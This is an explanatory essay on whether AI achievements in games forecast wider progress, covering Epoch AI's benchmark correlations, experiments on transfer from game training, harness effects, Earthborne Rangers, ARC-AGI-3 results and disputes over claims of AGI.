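Suppose that in 2016 someone had used AlphaGo's victory to forecast AI progress only in fields where a program can check the result. The forecast would have covered formal proofs, faster sorting routines and the rebuilding of compiled software, and AI has since done well at all of them. It would not have included dates. AlphaProof's Olympiad medal was eight years away and the Riemann hypothesis ten. It would also have left out medical advice, teaching and most office work. AI has made progress there too, but mainly because of language models, which AlphaGo's win gave no reason to expect.

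The objection therefore limits what a game milestone can forecast, but the milestone still has some predictive value. Fields without clear rewards can also develop them. Lean proofs became a practical target for AI only after volunteers had spent years translating ordinary mathematics into a form that a computer can check, and other fields could do similar work. If hospitals recorded every patient's outcome after each piece of advice, medicine would have a somewhat clearer reward, although developers would still have to wait ten years to see which patients had strokes.

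## Are models that play games better also better at other things?

AlphaGo could only play Go, so anyone who wanted to forecast broader AI progress from its win had to argue about whether its method would work on other tasks. Researchers can test language models more directly, because the same model can play Tetris, fix software, take a chemistry exam and draft a report. They can check whether the models that are best at games are also best at the other tasks.

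If models that play games better are also better at other tasks, skill at games might be helping with the other tasks, or both abilities might come from something else, such as more training data and computing power. Comparing scores can show that the abilities go together, but it takes an experiment to find out whether one causes the other.

### How closely the scores agree

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares tests by rank correlation. This number is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other. For *n* models whose ranks on the two tests differ by *d*, it is

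*ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]*

Suppose a coding test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and a game ranks them C, A, B, D, E. A and B each move one place and C moves two, so the squared differences in rank add up to 6, and Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Across 17 tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, about the same agreement as in the example. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. A model that does well at mathematics usually does well at coding too. (Epoch AI's method note mentions 15 tests and reverses the 0.79 and 0.68 figures, so one version contains an error.)

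Epoch AI gives reasons why these figures may be too high. Some pairs of tests have only five models in common. The models also differ greatly in age. METR's test of how long a task a model can complete covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. In a primary school, taller children tend to read better because both height and reading ability increase with age, but height would be little help in picking the best reader in one class. A game score may be just as little help in choosing between two models released in the same month.

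### The general-capability component

Epoch AI groups tests into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other in its correlations, with no category for games. Its component analysis, which aims to reduce a long list of scores to as few numbers as possible, does include games.

Each model can be plotted as a point, with its coding score on one axis and its game score on the other. If the two scores are strongly correlated, the points lie close to a slanted line, and a model's position along that line is enough to estimate both scores closely. When both sets of scores are rescaled to have the same spread, position along the line accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variation between models, where *r* is the correlation. That is 87% for a correlation of 0.73, but only 50% for unrelated tests. With dozens of tests, the same calculation finds the weighted sum of scores that spreads the models out most,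 which is called the first component. If dozens of tests had nothing in common, the first component would account for only a small share of the variation.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component holds about half. Every test has a positive weight in it, so a model that scores high on the component tends to score high on everything. This is the general-capability component. BALROG, a suite of games that includes the notoriously difficult dungeon game *NetHack*, weighs about as much in it as tests of coding and mathematics do:

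| Test | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.30 |
| Aider polyglot | Coding in several languages | 0.29 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Contest mathematics | 0.28 |
| BALROG | Games | 0.27 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Very hard mathematics | 0.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 0.23 |

So models that play BALROG's games better are generally better at other things. The size of the component is less certain because many models lacked scores on many of the tests. Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models, which may make the scores look more alike than they are. The school problem applies here too, because newer models do better at nearly everything.

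Epoch AI also ran the calculation on random data to see how large a component chance alone would produce. Compared with that baseline, only one other component was large enough to examine, and it was borderline. Models that score high on it are good at operating a computer and at simulated office work, and worse at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. *Factorio*, a game about building automated factories, has a large weight on this component, as do the office tasks, so games don't all measure the same thing.

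An informal 2026 analysis of Epoch AI's data supports a similar point about chess. Its author grouped 27 tests by how similarly they rated the same models. Chess puzzles, in which a model must find the best move in a position, fell in the same group as tests of software repair, website building, command-line work and professional office tasks. The author guessed that all of these need several steps of reasoning. This would make sense, since a language model uses the same network to find a chess move and to fix a bug, whereas Deep Blue used chips designed for chess.

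But the author didn't expect the groups to last. For many pairs of tests, only a few models had scores on both. Three statistical methods all put chess puzzles in that group, but they placed some other tests differently. A test of guessing where a photograph was taken was grouped with science and mathematics exams, and the author had no good explanation for that.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared eight models' results on its six video games with their scores on 20 established tests. Results on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, correlated with mathematics and coding scores, while results on *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom drama, correlated with language scores. The paper also predicted the models' ranking in each game from their scores on five kinds of test. The predicted ranking for Sokoban correlated at 0.93 with the real one, but a close match is easy to get when fitting six numbers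 to eight models. Even so, the predictions for *Super Mario Bros.* and the number puzzle *2048* were poor.

### One ability or many?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why a single component accounts for so much of the variation in models' scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

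Training an AI on one task sometimes makes it good at others and sometimes doesn't. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early language models, trained only to predict the next word of web text, beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

In a deep world, a model that suddenly gets much better at games has probably improved at office work too, or soon will. In a contingent world, its developer may just have trained it on games. In that case, game scores could track other abilities for years and then stop as soon as a famous game benchmark gave developers a reason to train for it.

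Epoch AI thinks "Claudiness" is weak evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude has since become much better at mathematics, which could be because Anthropic later invested in that too or because general ability caught up. Developers also spend heavily on practice tasks for particular industries, which Epoch AI considers stronger evidence. That spending would be hard to explain if one ability drove everything, but the training could also help with tasks developers never targeted.

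One way to tell the two apart is to find an unusual test that no developer has trained for and see whether scores on it follow the general-capability component. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on. Tests that the best models fail also attract more attention, which makes abilities look more separate than they are.

Another way is to train a model on one thing and measure the rest, and several research teams have done this with games.

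### What training on games does to other skills

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models by self-play on three simple games: tic-tac-toe, a short negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which is poker played with a three-card deck. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with none for individual moves.

Each game's scores also needed a correction for any advantage from going first or second. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the first player and 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and gave only their moves.

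Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight exams, six in mathematics, one in science and one in general knowledge. The models had not been trained on any exam questions. For comparison, the team trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores across the eight exams, in percent.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
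|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A gain of ten points in mathematics and science from training on tic-tac-toe and poker is surprising. Kuhn poker alone produced most of the gain, raising the smallest model's score to 43.4%. A player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet will lose two chips by calling and one by folding. To see that folding is better, the model has to go through the cases and compare how much it loses in each, which is also a good way to approach a contest problem. Liu and colleagues used another language model to look for such habits in the written reasoning. Late in training, reasoning case by case appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions.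 Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

The large gains all went to "base" models, which have only been trained to predict text. A base model often has more ability than its answers show, because it hasn't been trained to work through a problem before answering. Playing games may have brought out ability that was already there. The last two models in the table had already been trained to work through problems, and they gained 2.0 and 1.4 points.

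*Stratagem* (2026), a successor to *SPIRAL*, also found smaller gains for a model already tuned to follow instructions, and attributes this to the smaller room for improvement. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama started at 23.9%, lower than either Qwen model in the table, and still gained only two points. Companies tune their commercial models far more heavily than Llama, so this kind of game training would probably help those models little. However, Liu and colleagues trained for only 400 rounds on eight chips, and a much larger effort might produce larger gains. Another reason for optimism is that training on several games beat training on a single game on six of the nine exams in *Stratagem*.

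Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, chose a model that had already been tuned, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text. In one game, two snakes on a 10×10 board compete for apples, and the model has to name the best and the worst next move. In the other, it sees two pictures of an object and has to say whether someone has turned it by 90 or 180 degrees. Xie and colleagues then tested it on mathematics, geometry and questions about scenes made of 3D blocks. They also ran several controls with Snake:

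| Training | Mathematics | Block scenes | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Snake, with reasoning hints | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| Snake, without hints | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| Snake, with random moves marked correct | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Imitating Snake moves | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

The row with random moves is the most useful control in these experiments. If the model had gained only from practice at writing out its reasoning in the right format, it should have gained about as much when the marking was random. It gained almost nothing with random marking, so it must have learned something from playing well.

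What the model learned helped much more with blocks than with mathematics. GPT-4o wrote hints for it, such as to count the grid steps to the nearest apple. Without these hints, its mathematics score rose by only 0.3 points. After training on both games, the model scored 50.6% in mathematics and 57.1% in geometry.

Xie and colleagues emphasize that this model beat one that other researchers had trained on mathematics problems. The margin was half a point in mathematics and 28.7 points in geometry. The geometry margin was so large because the mathematics-trained model scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry exams, where the untrained model had scored 45.6%. That drop probably has more to do with how the mathematics-trained model wrote its answers than with its ability in geometry. On the other exam, it did slightly better than the game-trained model.

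*lmgame-Bench* compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training on simplified versions of Sokoban or Tetris. Sokoban training raised the score on puzzles about stacking blocks on a grid from 9.0% to 29.5%, and nearly doubled the score on an easy form of Tetris. It also raised the score on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product, from 7.0% to 19.1%. The score went from 89.5% to 89.0% on grade-school mathematics and fell from 25.0% to 17.5% on a coding test. Tetris training gave smaller gains on the shop and the grid puzzles, and it also did not help with mathematics or coding.

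Some of the gain may come from practice with the format, since the tests used the same kind of prompts as the training. When the block puzzles came as plain text, with no grid, Sokoban training didn't help.

Improving a deep ability should improve every skill, but that didn't happen in these experiments. Training on a game improved performance on tasks that call for a similar procedure, and sometimes made other skills worse. That counts against the strongest form of the deep explanation, although large models may behave differently from small ones. The companies that make the leading models have published no comparable experiment. Those models finished Pokémon after training on text, code and many other things, so their general improvement probably contributed more to their progress at games than the reverse. A game score can still be a useful sign of that improvement if the model itself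 produced it.

### What the harness contributes

Developers can also raise a game score by improving the harness, without changing the model. The harness in *lmgame-Bench* replaces the picture of a board with a list of where everything is. It also stores recent moves and adds advice about past mistakes, which OpenAI's o3 writes for every model tested.

The harness raised the share of runs that beat random play from 60% to 87%. At *Candy Crush*, o3 scored 647 with the harness and 106 without it, slightly below the random player's 117. The lower score alone would suggest that o3 could not play the game.

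This harness mostly revealed abilities the models already had. It raised o3's Sokoban score from 2 to 8, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored zero with or without it. The harness only removes the need to read a picture, so the model still has to plan a route around the boxes.

Other harnesses give the model more help. When Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 2025, the software gave it data from the game's memory and a text map of the places it had explored, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*. Gemini could also hand difficult stretches to two helpers, one for finding routes and one for boulder-pushing puzzles. Both helpers were copies of Gemini, so Gemini still did the planning, but a person had decided which two tasks it would need help with.

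*Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Jev had finished the game in under a week, while chatbots had stalled for months. Jev takes a list of options with some facts about each, picks the one most likely to be best and gives a confidence level for its choice. It isn't a language model, and it can't see the screen or write text.

Andrew Boyd, founder of Standard Agents, ran the project with Claude Opus 5 as a coach. TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un'IA con l'aiuto di Claude Opus 5* reports that whenever Jev got stuck, Claude read the log and changed the options or facts that Jev received. The list of changes to the harness grew to 474 entries, almost all of which described a mistake and its repair. Jev had tried to walk through one closed entrance 53 times and had used the same staircase 124 times in ten minutes.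 Claude also cut the text Jev received by about two-thirds and replaced numbers with words. Online viewers sent in suggestions, some of which also went into the options.

Christian Mathiesen, of the software company Frigade, ran Jev separately. In the first version, Jev had to choose which buttons to press and never got out of Pallet Town, where the game begins. The next version read the game's memory, worked out which actions were possible and let Jev pick one. Mathiesen jokes in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide", which leads into an advertisement for Frigade's own guide software. Boyd's company sells tools for building AI agents, so Mathiesen and Boyd both had a reason to make their demonstrations impressive.

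Mathiesen's first attempt makes it very hard to believe that Jev was responsible for the headline result, so the result is weak evidence that a simple decision model can outdo large language models at a long task. Most of what it takes to finish Pokémon, such as knowing where to go and noticing that a door is closed, came from Claude and from the people who built the harness. The win is better evidence of Claude's ability to find and fix faults in software, a skill with obvious uses outside games.

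Comparing models on a game therefore requires giving them all the same harness, and even then the choice of harness can change the result. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with different harnesses.

### Learning a game by playing it

Epoch AI has two more recent game tests, and both show fast progress. One, SpireClimb, uses *Slay the Spire* and its sequel, in which the player climbs a tower and builds a deck of cards to fight monsters. According to Epoch AI's staff page for Benjamin Ou, who co-wrote the October 2026 report, the leading models now win more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, though a few months earlier they could barely beat the game. Players have written a great deal about *Slay the Spire*, so the models may have learned some of their skill from that writing.

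The other test, EBR-bench, uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI picked it partly because it is obscure, so a model is unlikely to have memorized it and has to learn by playing. The rationale is that learning an unfamiliar game, like learning an unfamiliar job, requires working something out from scratch. Models get the rulebook and a place to keep notes. They play the opening part of the game repeatedly, aiming to complete as many of 21 objectives as possible in the last few attempts.

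Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) first reported that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed flat over as many as 30 attempts, far below an expert player's 20 objectives. Much of the trouble was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight. They also kept returning to a few kinds of deck, though they had plenty of free attempts to try others. A guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI concluded in July that AI systems were still fairly limited by what they had seen in training.

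Within three months, that finding no longer held for newer models. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better way to measure learning, which gives a model ten attempts in some runs and only two in others. The learning score is the best result from the last two attempts of the ten-attempt runs minus the best result from the two-attempt runs. In July, learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more.

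Epoch AI also recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 provided usable results. The best person completed all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the leading models have scored above the median person on average and have sometimes matched the best person.

Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one card that makes fatigue and travel much less of a problem. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI called this a legitimate way to win but banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning, not whether a model could find one trick. Some other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, since none of them had made full use of it.

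The harness also affects scores. When a long session fills a model's working memory, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. When compaction came earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Thirteen points is nearly three of the 21 objectives, as much as most of the leading models gained from practice. An outside audit in July concluded that the setup was holding the models back. Epoch AI accepted much of that criticism but kept most of the setup because it wanted to see how well models organize their own notes.

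*Earthborne Rangers* comes close to the unusual test that could distinguish the deep explanation from the contingent one. Few developers would have thought of training on it, at least before July, yet scores on it rose along with scores on other tests. This is some evidence that general improvement extends to tasks developers didn't target. But developers have also been training their models to manage long tasks and keep notes, and the game rewards both, so someone who favors the contingent explanation could say that this training covered the skills the game requires. The game's rules and cards were also available before the models were trained. A cleaner test would use newly invented games and give the player no rulebook.

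## Unfamiliar games as a test of general ability: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 meets both of those conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation invented the test's games and doesn't tell players the rules or the goal. The test grew out of an argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by François Chollet, who was then an engineer at Google and later co-founded the foundation.

Chollet argued that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or extensive practice. Chinook's programmers built in knowledge of checkers, and OpenAI had OpenAI Five play 45,000 years of Dota 2. In the extreme case, a program that only looked up the best move for each of tic-tac-toe's 765 positions in a table would play perfectly but could not learn anything.

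Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition accounts for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 2,000. They would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first player is more intelligent, unless that player already knew a very similar game.

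Most users of AI don't care how it acquired a skill. If a hospital wants accurate readings of X-rays, a program that needed a million examples serves it as well as one that needed a hundred. The number of examples matters when a task is new or keeps changing, because then nobody has a million of them. It also matters for forecasting, since a system that learns quickly should cope with tasks its developers never thought of.

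### Earlier tests on many games

Other researchers had already tried to stop developers from preparing for one particular game. In 2005, a group at Stanford University started the General Game Playing competition. Programs receive the rules of a game in a formal language shortly before they play it, so their developers cannot write an opening book in advance. But the rules also gave each program a perfect simulator of the game, and programs built on Monte Carlo tree search won the competition several times.

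Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced the Arcade Learning Environment in 2013. It runs dozens of Atari games through one interface and gives a program only the picture, the score and the controls. Bellemare's team proposed that developers tune a method on a few games and then test it on the rest. DeepMind measured DQN and MuZero on Atari games, but it trained a new network for each game, so the scores didn't show whether a trained program could learn a new game quickly.

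Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles that each show a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds per puzzle. Language models did badly on these puzzles for five years, until OpenAI's o1 and o3 models learned to reason at length before answering.

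### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to find out what the problem is. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on ideas that people grasp very early, for example that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals.

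In an invented example, the screen shows a blue block, a wall with a gap, a striped pattern in one corner and a second pattern inside a box. The player presses each key once and finds that four of them move the block. When the block crosses a white square, the pattern in the corner turns by 90 degrees, with no explanation. The pattern in the box is a rotated copy of the one in the corner, so the player might guess that the two have to match before the block can enter the box. A good player would test this guess right away, while a bad one might wander the grid for another 50 moves.

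The foundation hired members of the public to set the human standard. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and 135 games ended up in the final sets. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen it before. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people could solve each one, though a typical participant would not have solved them all.

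For each level, the baseline is the number of actions that the middle person needed, among those who finished it. If an even number of people finished, it is the higher of the two middle numbers. If the baseline is *h* actions and the player takes *a*, the score for the level is

*score = (h / a)²*

If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 100, then *h/a* is 0.1 and the score is 0.01, or 1%. Because the ratio is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. The foundation wanted this penalty to discourage programs that try everything until something works.

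In official tests, though, the 1% case can hardly happen. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so a model would be stopped at 50 actions and score zero. The lowest score for finishing a level is therefore about (1/5)², or 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, and they add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline's number of actions on the first level, takes twice as many on the second and four times as many on the third, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15, or about 11%, although it finished three of the five levels.

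Only actions in the game count. A model can think for any length of time between moves, and its developers may have trained it on any amount of data.

### From under 1% to 100%

When the test came out in March 2026, every leading language model scored below 1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A model could score about that much by matching people on the first level of three of the 55 games and failing everything else. The first level is a tutorial that random play can sometimes finish.

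Much simpler programs had done better on a preview of the test in the summer of 2025. The winner, from Tufa Labs, was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up mapped the screens it had reached and how they connected. The foundation thought both programs explored as much as they could in the hope of hitting on a solution. The two programs played different games from the language models of 2026, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

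The foundation then studied 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had also scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often mistook a new game for a familiar one such as *Tetris* or *Breakout*. Chollet's argument gives reason to expect this mistake from a system whose skill comes mostly from what it has already seen.

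Scores rose quickly from July. The table gives each model's score in the foundation's common setup and, if available, its score in a harness adapted to the company's own software.

| 2026 | Model | Common setup | Company's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
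| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The later scores in the common setup come from the foundation's December 4 results, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize lists one score per model without naming the harness. Its score for Claude Fable 5.2 is 97.7%, which must come from the company's harness, since the model got 81.2% in the common setup.

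Claude Opus 5 was the first model to get beyond the early levels of many games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people, and sometimes translated a game into algebra. GPT-6 Astra went further in this direction, and ARC Prize reports that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the board and planning its moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

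A score of 100% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra matched people on every level, because a model earns slightly more than full marks on a level where it beats the human baseline, which can make up for a level where it is slower. To score 100%, a model still has to finish every level of every game.

### The dispute over harnesses

The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores reopened an argument about harnesses that the foundation thought it had settled. At the launch in March, it barred them from its official leaderboard. Each model got the same short prompt, which told it to win the game, and only the text of its reply carried over to the next turn. The foundation reasoned that a person can walk into the testing center and play without special help, so a generally intelligent system should be able to as well.

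An experiment supported the rule. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on other public games that the researchers hadn't had access to. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, compared with zero without it. On another game, BP35, it scored zero with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that a good score with a hand-built harness reflects its builders' ingenuity and does not carry over to new games.

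The Decoder's launch report described one of the two games as known and the other as unfamiliar. But TR87 isn't among the three games the *ARC-AGI-3* paper names as targets, and the paper leaves open whether the researchers had seen some version of it. If they hadn't, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another, which is a weaker result than the foundation's summary suggests. Either way, the 97.1% score shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send moves correctly. Without help, it lacked a way to keep track of what it had tried.

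OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) challenged the rule. OpenAI said it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score because the model had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks. One setting kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other condensed long sessions into summaries. With both enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official setup.

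The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% with the two settings. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI's title refers to a tripling, so the two percentages probably don't cover the same games. Even so, a large part of the low score clearly came from the setup. A person who forgot every thought after each move and could keep only a short note would also play an unfamiliar game badly.

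Chollet accepted much of this. He considered it fair to use general settings that any customer can switch on, but not harnesses that someone built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. The foundation now publishes both scores.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that 62.7% was the figure the benchmark supported. That figure is better for comparing models under identical conditions, but it is a worse guide to what Astra can do, because customers get the software that keeps its reasoning, and that software contains no strategies for the games. Astra's scores at different thinking settings support this. In the common setup, it scored 38.6% at the medium setting and 62.7% at the maximum. In OpenAI's harness, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upward. Extra thinking helped most when the model had to work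 things out again at each move.

The choice of harness also changes which model ranks first. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led by 11 points on the common setup, while GPT-6.2 Astra led with the companies' harnesses, so any ranking of the best models by their skill at learning new games is uncertain. But the rise since March is much too large for the harness to explain, since scores on the common setup alone went from 0.4% to 81.2%.

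### What a perfect score shows

Some people in the industry took Astra's result as the arrival of AGI. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that trained Astra, announced AGI's arrival on September 6. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed AGI had arrived but left users to decide. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither a definition nor enough evidence. Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

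The foundation also disagreed with Huang. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, although it defines AGI as learning any skill as efficiently as a person can. It calls Astra a step change but points out that the games are small, have fixed mechanics and always have a definite goal. Like Go and Dota 2, each game is a closed world with a verifiable reward, although the player has to discover both. A few minutes of experiments can reveal all the rules because they are few and never change. A new employee also has to work out unstated rules, but those depend on other people, who may disagree about them or change their minds.

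Another worry is that models train on similar puzzles, which the foundation believes happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. A company can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that type are new to the model. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers with no mention of colors. In its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the color code used in ARC puzzles.

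To try to prevent a repeat, the foundation published only 25 easy games and kept back 110 harder ones with different mechanics. But the format has been public since the 2025 preview, so a company could generate thousands of games in it. A system can also do well without being generally capable. Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's score in the common setup, although the contest used a separate set of hidden games.

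A test in a different format would help settle whether Astra's skill extends beyond ARC-AGI-3's grids. Jonathan Blow's puzzle game *The Witness* (2016), for instance, teaches its rules without words, through hundreds of panels on which the player draws a line. If Astra had only learned the conventions of those grids, it should do much worse on such panels. The test would need new panels with new symbols, because players have published solutions to the originals. For now, the best evidence that Astra's skill is broader is that it also outdid earlier models at *Earthborne Rangers*, which looks nothing like a colored grid.

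There is a good case that the result matters more than the foundation's caution implies. In the spring, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributed language models' failure to reach AGI to a specific limit. They could reason only in fields where they had plenty of knowledge and exact feedback, while people can reason about things they know nothing about. If that ability was the main thing missing, a model that learns strange games in fewer moves than most people has gained much of it. Simon Frieder, whose Fields Model Initiative came second in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, also considers this ability decisive. In the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, he says that on the way to AGI, how efficiently an AI acquires the skills for new kinds of task matters more than how many tasks it can solve after training.

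The strength of this case depends on what efficiency means. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, equated efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. Chollet's 2019 definition also counts what the learner knew beforehand, which the benchmark leaves out. Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read, and that experience may be why it needed few moves in a new game. People also bring experience from childhood to the test, and nobody has a good way to compare the two.

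Astra needed fewer moves than most people but cost about 17 times as much. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid its human testers up to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, or roughly $20 a game. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast, so this comparison probably won't hold for long.

For forecasting, the order of events in 2026 is more informative than the final score. In July, the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, asked how a model that could tackle famous open problems in mathematics could fail at more than nine in ten games that an ordinary person can beat. A score of 7.8% does not mean it failed that many, since the score also penalizes slow wins, but the contrast was real. The score was not a ceiling on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do elsewhere, because the model was already very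 strong at mathematics and programming. Its win at *Pokémon FireRed* did not forecast success at unfamiliar games either. Players have written guides to every part of Pokémon, but nobody had written one for the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and to focus it on tasks that call for new ideas. Faisal notes that the foundation thinks ARC-AGI-3 and the autumn's proofs in mathematics draw on the same abilities to set goals, explore, plan and remember. If so, Astra's success at the games confirmed a change already visible in mathematics.

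## How well did forecasters predict game milestones and what followed?

Hassabis and others say that AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 came a decade earlier than expected. That would be a reason to expect other advances sooner only if experts really thought Go would take much longer, and if whatever misled them about Go also misleads them about other fields.

### Was the win a decade early?

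Just before the match, Brundage looked for the forecasts behind the claim in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. He knew of no careful poll of experts. Rémi Coulom, who designed the Go program Crazy Stone, had made a pessimistic prediction in Wired, but other well-informed people disagreed. Michael Bowling, who had essentially solved a simple form of poker by computer, had told Brundage a year earlier that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would pass the best human players in four years, which was off by one year. But progress slowed after 2011, so he would probably have predicted a later date in 2014.

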